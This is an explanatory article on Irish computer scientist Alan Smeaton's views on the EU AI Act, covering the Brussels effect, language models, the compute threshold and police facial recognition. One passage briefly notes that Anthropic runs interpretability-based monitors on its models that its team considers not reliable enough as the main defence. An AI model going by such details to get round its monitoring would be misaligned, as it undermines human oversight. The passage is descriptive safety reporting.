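# Alan Smeaton's views on the EU AI Act and the regulation of AI

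## Who is Alan Smeaton, and what is the EU AI Act?

Alan Smeaton is emeritus professor of computing at Dublin City University (DCU). He joined the Irish government's AI Advisory Council, an independent group of experts, when it began work in January 2024. In August 2026 he became a board member of the AI Office of Ireland, which coordinates enforcement of the EU's AI Act in the country.

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages, and some of its heaviest duties will not take effect before December 2027. Smeaton has talked publicly about AI for years but much less about the Act, and most of his recorded views on it come from one parliamentary hearing in June 2025.

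### Research career

Smeaton studied at University College Dublin and started out in information retrieval, the science behind search engines. *Alan Smeaton MRIA* (2021), his essay for the Royal Irish Academy, describes the work as matching a user's query against a collection of documents and using statistics to find the most relevant ones. After the World Wide Web arrived, the field split between researchers who joined search companies and had access to their data and computers, and publicly funded researchers, including Smeaton, who had a small fraction of those resources.

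He moved on to images and then to video, and founded TRECVid, an evaluation exercise in which research groups test their video-search methods on the same material. His later projects include neck-worn sensors that monitor the health of calves and the diagnosis of knee injuries from MRI scans. They also include making and detecting deepfakes, images in which software has replaced one person's likeness with another's.

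He was already wary in that essay of what people sell as AI. He wrote that Cambridge Analytica's system for targeting Facebook advertising in the 2016 US presidential election was called AI but was a simple linear regression in Microsoft Excel. He also thought that most of the real progress in his own research area was by then coming from publicly funded work. He wrote this 21 months before ChatGPT was released, and that view does not apply to large language models (models trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language), because private companies build nearly all the leading ones.

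From 2013 to 2019 Smeaton was a founding director of the Insight Centre for Data Analytics, a publicly funded research centre with a base at DCU. He also spent seven years on the board of the Irish Research Council, a state funding body, and holds the Royal Irish Academy's gold medal. A promotional profile, Academic Speakers Bureau's *Alan F. Smeaton*, reports more than 700 refereed publications and over €14 million in research funding. He trained in computer science, not law, and came to regulation late, through the Advisory Council.

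### The Advisory Council and the AI Office of Ireland

The Council first met on 17 January 2024. Its members are unpaid volunteers who speak as individuals and not for their employers, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council will provide independent expert advice to government*. They meet at least three times a year and advise ministers directly or through a cabinet committee. The first fourteen members included academics, start-up founders, a former head of communications at a trade union, and employees of OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. After changes in November 2024, the Council had fifteen members.

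The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* lists three tasks for the Council. Members respond to specific government requests, draw up their own workplan on matters they think pressing, and communicate with the public, including through media interviews, to demystify AI and promote trustworthy uses of it. Members who give interviews are therefore doing work the government asked of the Council, but they speak only for themselves.

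The Council's collective advice is a different thing from Smeaton's opinions. In February 2025, for example, it published *Helping to Shape Ireland's AI Future*, with recommendations that eolas Magazine groups under six headings:

- skills and work
- the AI ecosystem
- literacy and education
- sovereignty and infrastructure
- biometrics and the public service
- the creative sector

Smeaton was a member at the time, but that alone does not tell anyone which of the recommendations he argued for, or how warmly.

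He has since left the Council. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, described him as a former member when announcing his appointment to the board of the AI Office of Ireland on 5 August 2026 (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board*, 2026). The seven-member board also includes Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin who had served on the Council too. Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland* reports that members serve for five years, so Smeaton's term should end after the last of the Act's postponed duties takes effect.

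Ireland chose to spread enforcement of the Act over existing regulators, and fifteen authorities now hold powers under it, from the Central Bank to the Data Protection Commission. The AI Office coordinates them, gives them access to technical expertise and acts as the country's single point of contact. The Office, which Smeaton now helps to oversee, must also drive AI innovation and adoption, so it has to both help implement the Act and encourage the industry the Act regulates.

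### Public statements on AI

Smeaton wrote about AI for the general public well before he had any official role. The author page RTÉ's *Alan Smeaton* lists his articles for Brainstorm, the national broadcaster's site for writing by academics, and they go back to 2018. One from July of that year bears the title *Why AI will not outsmart us*. The main occasions since the arrival of ChatGPT are these:

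- 9 January 2023: an interview with Claire Byrne on RTÉ Radio 1 about chatbots, which his research centre publicised in Insight Centre's *Professor Alan Smeaton talks AI Chatbots with Claire Byrne* (2023). He returned to her programme in March to discuss ChatGPT.
- Spring 2023: an interview on RTÉ's Six One News about AI in politics and society, listed in Insight Centre's *Prof Alan Smeaton, Prof Tomás Ward and Prof Barry O’Sullivan discuss AI* (2023). In May he was on RTÉ Radio 1 again, after a newspaper had printed a hoax article about fake tan. He said that nobody can reliably detect whether a text is fake, according to Insight Centre's *Prof Alan Smeaton talks to RTE* (2023).
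- 4 September 2023: a conversation on RTÉ Radio 1 about AI and employment. In the edited text, RTÉ's *What jobs won't disappear due to AI?*, he calls generative AI a convenient assistant that "cannot replace human decision-making" and asks for broad public education about it. Regulation does not come up.
- 21 May 2024: an article for RTÉ Brainstorm on large language models.
- 2024 or later: a podcast for the law firm William Fry, undated but recorded while he was on the Council. His host was Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm and a fellow member. William Fry's *Artificial Intelligence* presents the episode as a technical explainer.
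- 18 November 2024: an article on generative AI in education. Banning it is pointless if its use is undetectable, he argues in Insight Centre's *AI is coming to the classroom* (2024).
- 10 June 2025: evidence to the Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a committee of both houses of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas.
- 25 July 2025: comments to The Irish Times (2025) for a special report, on deepfakes and AI-written student essays. The same summer he appeared in the Sunday Independent on using AI to cut electricity costs.

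According to its abstract, Smeaton's undated conference talk *Riding the AI Wave that Never Ends* also covers "some of the regulatory requirements for when AI is used", but the abstract doesn't indicate what he thinks of them. There are no known public statements by Smeaton on AI regulation from late 2025 or 2026. When he joined the board of the AI Office, the Department published remarks by two ministers and the new chairperson, Mary Doyle, but none by him.

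On most of these occasions Smeaton was explaining a technology to people who were new to it. His views on the AI Act itself are on record from the June 2025 hearing, which was the committee's first meeting. According to Insight Centre's *Insight members address Joint Oireachtas Committee on AI* (2025), he and Susan Leavy, an assistant professor at University College Dublin, attended as researchers from the centre. Ciarán Seoighe, deputy chief executive of Research Ireland, the state research funder, also attended.

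Science Foundation Ireland and the Irish Research Council had merged the year before to form Research Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *Impact of AI on Ireland’s energy demands* (2025). Smeaton had ties to both, as Insight was a Science Foundation Ireland centre and he had sat on the Irish Research Council's board.

He and Leavy were also members of the Advisory Council, so their answers could be mistaken for the Council's. Ahern presented the Council's recommendations at a separate hearing two weeks later, on 24 June. According to Trinity College Dublin, she pressed for a well-resourced AI Office and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before selling them. The questions on 10 June lasted nearly two and a half hours and covered health, education, sustainability and many other subjects. The news site Gript quotes Smeaton's answers on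 whether companies would follow the Act outside Europe and how Ireland should weigh regulation against innovation.

### How the AI Act works

The Act takes a risk-based approach, setting duties according to how dangerous a use of AI is. To know its obligations, a company must first identify what its system is for. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* describes four tiers of risk.

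The top tier consists of practices that the Act bans because they pose an unacceptable risk. One example is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them worse than that behaviour justifies. The next tier is high-risk uses, which are legal but carry the heaviest duties, such as certification against standards and supervision once the system is in use. It covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses in eight areas. One of these areas is employment, where a typical use is software that ranks job applicants.

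The third tier covers systems that might mislead people about what they are dealing with, such as chatbots. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, counts as minimal risk and carries no new duties under the tiers. The Act exempts some uses altogether, including national security, scientific research and purely personal use.

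General-purpose AI models fit badly into a scheme that classifies AI by use, because each model has many uses. The models behind ChatGPT, for example, can draft a poem or sift job applications. The Act therefore has separate rules for the companies that provide such models. These companies must document how they built the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models, those that could pose "systemic" risks to the EU as a whole, must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these rules itself through its EU AI Office, which is separate from the AI Office of Ireland.

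The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most other duties, it is €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000 for the same offence.

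The EU has changed the Act's timetable since Smeaton spoke to the committee. In 2026 it amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify compliance. Parliament approved the law on 16 June and the Council of the EU on 29 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026), and it entered into force on 27 July. Its main effect was to delay the duties for listed high-risk uses, which were due to begin in August 2026, by 16 months and those for high-risk products by a year.

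The Omnibus kept the four tiers and made the law stricter in one place, by banning AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. It also extended some exemptions to slightly larger companies and gave the EU AI Office more of the enforcement over general-purpose AI. These are the dates as of December 2026:

| Date | What applies |
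|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans; a duty on companies to ensure staff know enough about AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as those for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Watermarking of AI-generated content; the two new bans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk products |

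On 10 June 2025, only the rules in the first row of the table were in effect. The rules for the models behind ChatGPT were still seven weeks away, and nobody at the hearing could point to a company that the Act had forced to change a high-risk system. Smeaton was therefore predicting the Act's effect on companies when he spoke to the committee, and he based his prediction on an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation.

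## Why does Smeaton expect companies to follow the AI Act outside Europe?

Smeaton made his prediction at a hearing on 10 June 2025, in answer to a question about values. Susan Leavy had said the most important question for Irish lawmakers was how to develop AI with European values at its centre. The committee's chairman, Malcolm Byrne, agreed, but worried that the United States and China were taking a different direction on regulation. According to Gript, he asked how European values could be applied globally. Leavy did not think they could, but said Europe could be "the best in class" and lead by example, and that others might copy an approach that gave good results.

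Smeaton was more hopeful that companies would follow the AI Act outside Europe. He said that a company from elsewhere must meet European rules to sell in Europe. It could in principle keep a laxer version for everyone else, but he asked who would want "ChatGPT Europe and ChatGPT for the rest of the world", since the overhead would be too high. After the GDPR, companies had raised their standards to its level everywhere because one standard is easier to manage, and he said "I hope and think" that the expectation was the same for the AI Act.

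Smeaton's wording is partly a wish and partly a forecast. In the remarks that Gript quotes, he gave no figures and named no company that had raised its standards worldwide. The EU can fine a company that breaks the Act in Europe, but the Act does not oblige the company to treat customers in Texas or Brazil the same way. That is a business decision, and Smeaton's argument depends on how much a second version would cost.

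### The Brussels effect

The idea is well known among lawyers. Anu Bradford of Columbia University set it out in her 2012 article *The Brussels Effect*, which describes how the EU exports its standards without treaties or other countries' cooperation. She distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules to their business elsewhere because it suits them. In the de jure form, foreign governments pass laws that resemble the EU's.

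In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions for the effect. The EU needs a consumer market too large for companies to give up, regulators who can enforce its rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. It must also regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it in their interest not to divide production between markets. She thinks this last condition explains the most, because it separates the cases where companies follow one rule globally from those where they don't.

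Smeaton's argument relies on the first and last conditions. He also said that other "jurisdictions" had adopted the GDPR's standard to avoid having two products, but governments don't sell the products and have different reasons for adopting EU rules. Bradford points to lobbying by local companies that already follow those rules, and to the appeal of a detailed law that a smaller country can use as a template.

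### When is one version cheaper than two?

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI when the Act was still a proposal. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, compare the costs on each side of the decision. A simplified version of their comparison is that a company already complying in Europe will give everyone the European version if

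*D > N × c + L*

Here *D* is the yearly cost of keeping a second version, *N* is the number of customers outside the EU, *c* is the extra cost of applying EU rules to each of those customers, and *L* is the profit the company loses if they like the compliant product less. The money already spent on complying in Europe doesn't affect the choice, because the company pays it either way.

Suppose a chatbot company has 100 million customers outside the EU. All the figures below are invented.

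| What the EU rule requires | Second version, per year | EU rules for everyone, per year | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different training data | €30 million | €20 million (€0.20 per customer) | One version, by €10 million |
| Different training data and human reviewers | €30 million | €50 million (€0.50 per customer) | Two versions, by €20 million |
| Switching off a popular feature | €2 million | €20 million in lost profit | Two versions, by €18 million |

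The break-even point in the first two rows is €0.30 per customer. Smeaton's argument holds in the first row and fails in the other two, even though the company, its customers and its European market are the same in all three.

Siegmann and Anderljung explain the difference by when a company has to "fork" a product, or split it into separate versions. A rule about training data forces an early fork, so the company must build two systems almost from scratch and maintain both. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3, a 2020 forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, cost $4.6 million, and companies now spend far more. A rule about a product's surface features lets the company fork it later and more cheaply. For example, after the rules changed in 2018, Tesla used a software update to cut back its Autopilot driver-assistance functions in the EU but not elsewhere.

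ChatGPT, the product Smeaton chose, is subject to both kinds of rule. The duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine requires only a line of text, which a company could show only to Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung see a modest chance that companies would show such notices everywhere, since removing them might look dishonest. The duties on the underlying model fit Smeaton's argument much better. Once a company has documented a model and tested it for dangers, it can offer the same model in Europe and the United States without repeating the work, so *c* is close to zero. The Act's human oversight duties for high-risk uses support his argument less well, because serving more customers may require more staff.

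### Is the GDPR a good precedent?

The evidence on the GDPR itself mostly supports Smeaton. Siegmann and Anderljung conclude that it had a strong de facto effect, and that companies outside Europe adopted its standards for their operations worldwide. Microsoft requires all its suppliers to comply with it. Australian software firms with no customers in the EU have therefore come under pressure from multinational clients to comply too. This effect is wider than Smeaton described.

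There are exceptions even here. In January 2021 WhatsApp introduced a compulsory privacy update but applied some of the most widely criticised parts only to users outside Europe. Its owner, Facebook, evidently thought that having separate privacy terms for Europe was worth the extra work.

Smeaton was generalising from the GDPR, and the two researchers doubt that a rule about personal data tells us much about rules for AI. They argue that complying with the GDPR is mostly a fixed cost, and that companies collect and organise data at the start of production, so a separate version for Europe would have to split off early. Both features encourage companies to offer a single version everywhere, which made the GDPR unusually well suited to spreading. Many of the AI Act's requirements lack one or both features.

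Governments also had a reason to copy the GDPR that doesn't apply to the AI proposal the researchers studied. Personal data can flow freely from the EU only to countries whose data protection the European Commission judges adequate, so passing a similar law makes trade easier for a country's companies. In 2019 and 2020, thirteen countries adopted their first privacy laws and another thirteen updated theirs, and the GDPR influenced nearly all of them.

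Some US states moved the same way without any such decision from Brussels. In 2018 California passed a privacy law with many similarities to the GDPR, and Virginia followed in 2021, although repeated attempts in Washington State failed. These laws indirectly support Smeaton's case, because as more places adopt strict rules, companies have fewer customers for a laxer version and less reason to keep one. But they are privacy laws, and a state that copies the GDPR may still reject the AI Act's approach. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* notes that the UK and the US have deliberately taken a different approach to regulating AI. It nonetheless argues that the main drivers of the effect are largely undiminished, and that overconfident EU lawmakers will be to blame if it fades.

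Not everyone would welcome Smeaton's prediction coming true. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, calls conditions on market access coercive, whereas Bradford says the EU need not coerce anyone because market forces are enough. The ITIF paper also objects that people in other countries end up under rules they had no vote on. Countries can decline to follow the good example Leavy describes, but under Smeaton's mechanism their citizens get the European version whether or not their governments want it.

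### What have companies done since he spoke?

The closest thing to a direct test of Smeaton's expectation is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published a month after the hearing. The code is voluntary, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, Google and Facebook applied an earlier voluntary EU code, on online hate speech, worldwide.

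Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The European Commission's list of signatories, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also includes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, refused to sign. According to Euronews (2025), its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". None of the big Chinese developers is on the Commission's list.

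Companies had reasons beyond goodwill to sign the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta must still obey the Act itself. The signatures are therefore good evidence for the first step of Smeaton's argument, that companies will conform in order to sell in Europe, but weaker evidence for the last step, because the code does not show what a company does for customers elsewhere.

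OpenAI's account of its own compliance has the same limitation. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026 the company set out how its work on safety, security and transparency aligns with the code. If those practices cover a single model used worldwide, people outside Europe benefit from them too. But the account does not show which practices OpenAI adopted because of the EU and which it would have had anyway.

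Enforcement may produce clearer evidence. Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office has been able to demand access to models and order companies to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. The questions covered how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Such changes would be hard to confine to Europe, because a company trains and secures its model before any customer sees it.

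The EU's capacity to press such questions is uncertain. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU introduced a team of 38 officials in July 2026 to rein in AI companies. The policy group Pour Demain thinks the AI Office needs at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. So Bradford's second condition, capable regulators, is only partly met.

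Companies can also sell a product everywhere except Europe, an option Smeaton left out. In June 2026 Apple said it would withhold its new Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU, with no release date. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reported Apple's claim that regulators had rejected every proposal it made, while ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reported that each side blamed the other. Apple was willing to run one service for Europe and another for the rest of the world.

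However, the law at issue was the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies from favouring their own products. Siegmann and Anderljung guessed in 2022 that much of that law would not spread well, because companies could treat Europe separately. Apple's decision fits their guess and is weak evidence about the AI Act. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports a finding about the GDPR itself that is more awkward for Smeaton, linking data protection rules to the later arrival of language models in Europe. A delay is compatible with his argument, since the company eventually complies, but until then a "ChatGPT for the rest of the world" exists without a European version.

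The theory makes its firmest prediction about a part of the Act that has not yet taken effect. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies were particularly likely to adopt EU rules globally for some high-risk products, such as medical devices and certain systems for managing workers. The EU postponed the duties for these products in 2026. The delay does not directly affect the rules for general-purpose models, as Lawfare points out, but it raises doubt about Bradford's third condition, the political will to be strict. A company that has seen the EU postpone its rules once has a reason to wait before rebuilding a global product around them.

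### How did the committee use his evidence?

In its December 2025 report, the Joint Committee drew on Smeaton's words to argue that regulation and innovation can coexist. It credited them to Research Ireland, a state agency whose deputy chief executive gave evidence alongside him. The error is understandable, and The Irish Times also described Leavy as "Research Ireland's" in its account of the hearing. But readers of the committee's report could mistake Smeaton's own view for the agency's position.

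Byrne made a similar point in The Journal, an Irish news site, writing that the committee wants innovators to work with confidence in an "appropriately regulated" environment. Smeaton's GDPR argument partly supports this, because regulation won't necessarily drive companies away if they would rather meet European rules than leave the European market.

Experience with the GDPR does not show clearly whether the AI Act will make companies less inventive. Siegmann and Anderljung call the evidence weak and inconclusive. One study they cite, based on interviews with German start-ups that work with personal data, could not establish whether the GDPR had helped or hurt innovation. Other researchers found that it favoured large companies by making it harder for new ones to enter the market. Smeaton's point about overheads does not remove that worry, because OpenAI can spread the fixed cost of compliance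 over customers around the world, while a start-up that sells only in Ireland has to recover it from Irish customers.

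## What has Smeaton said about risk and about large language models?

Smeaton had written about the AI Act a year before the hearing, but only in the last paragraph of *What are Large Language Models*, a May 2024 article for RTÉ's Brainstorm site. The article is mostly a technical explanation for general readers, though it also sets out his unease about the companies that build these models. That September, Smeaton (2024) returned to the same questions in *Understanding Foundation Models*, written for other researchers, and changed some of his answers.

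### How he explains the models

In the article Smeaton describes a large language model as a statistical model of which items occur together in its training data. Training arranges words in an "embedding space", and he asks readers to picture coloured balls laid out on a flat surface so that similar colours lie close together. In the same way "king" ends up near "queen" and "computer" near "keyboard", while "queen" and "keyboard" lie far apart. (Real embedding spaces have far more than two dimensions.)

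To convey the scale, he then says that GPT-4's training text, printed as books, would fill a shelf 650 km long, which is longer than Ireland, and that his laptop would need 2.9 million years to do the calculations.

Smeaton, who had spent years working on search, compared the way companies advertised the size of their language models to an earlier contest between search engines. Google would claim to have indexed 4 billion web pages, then AltaVista would claim 4.5 billion and Inktomi 5 billion. They stopped comparing sizes once Google reached 8 billion, and he thought the same might happen with language models.

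### Can the models reason?

Smeaton was sceptical when some commentators claimed in 2024 that larger models would reason and plan better than people. He accepted that larger models did better on some logic tasks, but doubted that increasing their size would always help. As a counter-example, he cited the French company Mistral, whose much smaller models he said outperformed GPT-4 in tests of logic and reasoning.

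His own paper supports a more modest claim. It compares Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with LLaMA-1, an older Meta model about five times as large. Mistral-7B did better on some tasks.

By September he was more willing to credit the models with reasoning. He describes a test with two sentences in "leet speak", in which numbers replace letters. One is a saying about intelligence that appears online many times in that form, and the other, "this is the best paper ever", appears nowhere online. GPT-3 could decipher the second only after it had deciphered the first, while Claude 3 and GPT-4 could decipher it without the first. He took this as a sign of greater commonsense reasoning, though one sentence is weak evidence.

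Smeaton attributed the improvement to new training techniques rather than size, particularly "grokking", in which a model that has trained for a very long time abruptly becomes almost perfect at a task. He offered the same explanation to Newsweek for a forthcoming OpenAI model known as Strawberry, according to Insight Centre's *Prof Alan Smeaton explains ‘grokking’ in Newsweek* (2024). When OpenAI released that model as o1, it instead credited reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and letting the model work for longer before replying. Smeaton was right to look to training methods, but grokking, which researchers first documented in small networks learning arithmetic, was probably the wrong one.

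Models can now do far more than decipher puzzles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that month of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the same month. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months.

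These results show that such systems can reason better than most people, so the commentators Smeaton doubted were right about that. His narrower point, that size alone would not be enough, is harder to judge because the leading developers seldom publish the size of their models and outsiders can't separate the effect of size from that of better training.

### Do companies understand what they sell?

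Smeaton's main worry in the article was that big technology companies were "focusing on deploying AI and not on understanding it". He put this down to money. He set aside the fear that AI would learn to plan and "take over the world".

He wrote that "we do not yet know anything" about the internal structure of these models, which was slightly too strong even then. On the day the article appeared, Anthropic published research that identified millions of recognisable concepts inside one of its Claude models. Smeaton's paper explains the method used in this work. Researchers feed in text and record which artificial neurons activate. They then train a second model to find combinations of neurons that each have a single meaning, and check whether it can rebuild the original activity from those combinations.

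He compared this with the work of Hans Berger, who in July 1924 used electrodes to record electrical activity in the human brain. A century later, neuroscientists still cannot cure Parkinson's disease or dementia, so Smeaton expected progress on AI models to be slow too. But he warned against taking the comparison too far, because the largest language model had only about 0.3% as many connections as a brain. A model's connections also stay fixed after training unless a developer fine-tunes it, while the brain's keep changing.

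Anthropic's experience since then mostly supports what he said about the difficulty. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved hard. The team is moving towards safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into readable text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based partly on tools that do this. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

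A developer can therefore detect some of what happens inside a model without being able to explain fully how it reaches its answers. Smeaton's charge of neglect doesn't fit Anthropic well, because it pays a team to study the question. His complaint about the order of events fits better, since Anthropic has kept releasing more capable models while that work remains unfinished.

### Will better models replace bigger ones?

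At the June 2025 hearing, Smeaton drew on his comparison with search engines to predict that "my model is bigger" would give way to "my model is better", and that developers would build models that use less energy.

The first half was already partly true. In a chart that Smeaton reproduced in 2024, the largest models have no published size. The chart compares 24 models on standard tests, and one with only about 8 billion parameters scores close to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. Smeaton noted that the tests did not fully cover some abilities, including complex mathematics.

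Developers kept building large models, however. Two months after his article appeared, Mistral released one with 123 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the small model he had praised. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) found that models' resource needs were growing faster than the available computing power.

There is some evidence that each increase in a model's size improves performance less than it used to. In The Varsity's *Is bigger better?* (2025), the AI researcher Sara Hooker says that doubling the computing power yields "a measly two percentage points" of performance. A company may still pay for those two points if its rivals do. Companies therefore now advertise their models as better rather than bigger, though making a model bigger is still one way to improve it.

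Energy is a harder test, because a model can use less of it per answer while the industry uses more in total. If a developer halves the energy per answer and people ask three times as many questions, consumption rises by half. Smeaton's forecast was about the models. The forecast about Ireland's energy demand came from Ciarán Seoighe of Research Ireland, who told the same hearing that AI's effect would be less steep than many people believed, The Irish Times reported.

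A witness told the committee in June 2026 that AI can produce a weather forecast on an ordinary laptop in a fraction of a second, according to The Irish Times' *Separate good AI from bad AI in deciding data centre policy* (2026). But he stressed that such systems are tiny compared with large language models, so the example is weak evidence of how many resources the products Smeaton had in mind need.

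The outlook for total demand is more worrying. Data centres, which do much besides AI, used about 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. UCC's *Hannah Daly speaks at Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a working paper on the effects of adding 5.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, a figure based on a market survey. Running constantly at full power, that capacity would use about 51 terawatt-hours a year, more than the whole country uses now. Much of it may never be built, but investors are evidently not planning for demand to fall.

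### What did he expect the Act to do?

Smeaton's 2024 article ends by calling it "comforting" that the Act would stop some of what companies had been doing. EU governments gave the Act their final approval on the day the article appeared. He listed three duties and thought they would create a more level playing field:

- Companies could not use content unless they owned it or had legal access to it.
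- They would have to provide an inventory of their training data.
- They would have to show how they detect and reduce bias in that data.

This is a fair summary for a general reader, but it makes the Act sound stricter than it is. EU copyright law often lets developers copy material they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, and the summary of training data they must publish is much less detailed than an inventory. The full duty to examine data for bias applies to high-risk systems. The developer of a general-purpose model has to document its methods for detecting bias but does not have to publish that document.

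Training data also creates a privacy risk, which Smeaton explains in his paper. The more often a fact appears in the data, the more likely a model is to reproduce it. A model might therefore reveal the US president's home address, but it would not reveal Smeaton's. If a robbery at his house had been widely reported, however, a model might be able to reconstruct his address from the coverage. He would not learn of this risk from a published summary of the training data, since it describes sources in general terms.

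He did not discuss the Act's four risk tiers in the article, and none of the answers that Gript quotes from the 2025 hearing deals with them.

### The computing threshold for systemic risk

The Act's "systemic risk" category carries extra duties and is meant for general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The European Commission can place a model in this category after considering criteria such as its test results and number of users. The Act also presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception.

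Smeaton's paper gives an estimate of 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, or just over twice the threshold. There is no known comment by him on the threshold itself. If he is right that size matters less than people assumed, though, the test could miss capable models. A common rule of thumb for the computing power used in training is

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or 7% of the threshold. Reaching the threshold with a model of that size would take more than 200 trillion tokens, about 16 times Smeaton's figure for GPT-4. He points out that smaller models need more training to match larger ones, but a developer could train a small model for much longer and remain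 well below the threshold.

That is not necessarily a fault, since a small model that catches up with GPT-4 is no longer among the most advanced and the category may not be meant for it. A more serious gap is that the threshold counts the computing power used before a model's release, including fine-tuning and creating artificial training data, but not what the model uses when it answers. OpenAI's o1 improved partly because of the computing power it used when answering.

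Hooker's figure suggests another problem. If one company trained a model with 0.7 × 10²⁵ operations and a competitor used twice as many, the two models' performance would differ by about two percentage points on her estimate, but only the competitor would automatically have to notify the Commission.

Smeaton's paper also gives reasons for caution about the obvious alternative, testing what models can do. Most tests measure a single ability, and companies may have trained their models on the questions. He also thinks that Chatbot Arena, a website where users had by then voted in more than 1.3 million contests between models, measures popularity rather than quality. Developers can at least estimate computing power before training begins. It makes sense as a first filter, provided that the Commission uses its power to add models that fall below the threshold.

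### A high-risk case: police facial recognition

The Act's categories for uses of AI, as opposed to models, depend on the setting, and facial recognition shows why. In June 2024 the Advisory Council published advice on the use of facial recognition by An Garda Síochána, the Irish police. Smeaton was a member of the Council, which approved the paper, but not of the six-member sub-group that produced it, so the paper is not evidence of his personal view.

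The AI Advisory Council's *Advice to Government* (2024) calls police facial recognition a high-risk technology and advises against buying or deploying it until independent experts have tested it in realistic conditions. The police had cited an algorithm with 99% accuracy in American government tests. The Council worked out what the detailed results would mean for a full Croke Park, Dublin's largest stadium:

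| If all 82,300 people were | False match rate | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| European men aged 20 to 35 | 0.00012 | about 10 |
| West African women | 0.00710 | about 584 |

A single accuracy figure hides a difference of almost 60 to one. The tests also compared mugshots with other mugshots, taken in good light with a cooperative subject, and the Council expected worse results from CCTV and body cameras. It also did not think that having an officer check each match would solve the problem, because studies have found that the software's suggestion sways people.

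The Council wanted the police to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, in line with the Act, before buying it. The Act's duties for listed high-risk uses have been postponed until December 2027. Until then, the safeguards the Council asked for will depend largely on Irish legislation and existing data protection law.

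## How does Smeaton want Ireland to balance regulation and innovation?

Smeaton told the Joint Committee in June 2025 that Ireland needed to find the "sweet spot" between innovation and regulation. He said it was important not to make a mistake about this like "another part of the world". He thought that Europeans "accept, welcome or want to see" more control over many aspects of society than people elsewhere do, and called this a "European characteristic". Gript reported that he advised Ireland to stay close to Europe on EU regulations and to both guide and work with its colleagues there.

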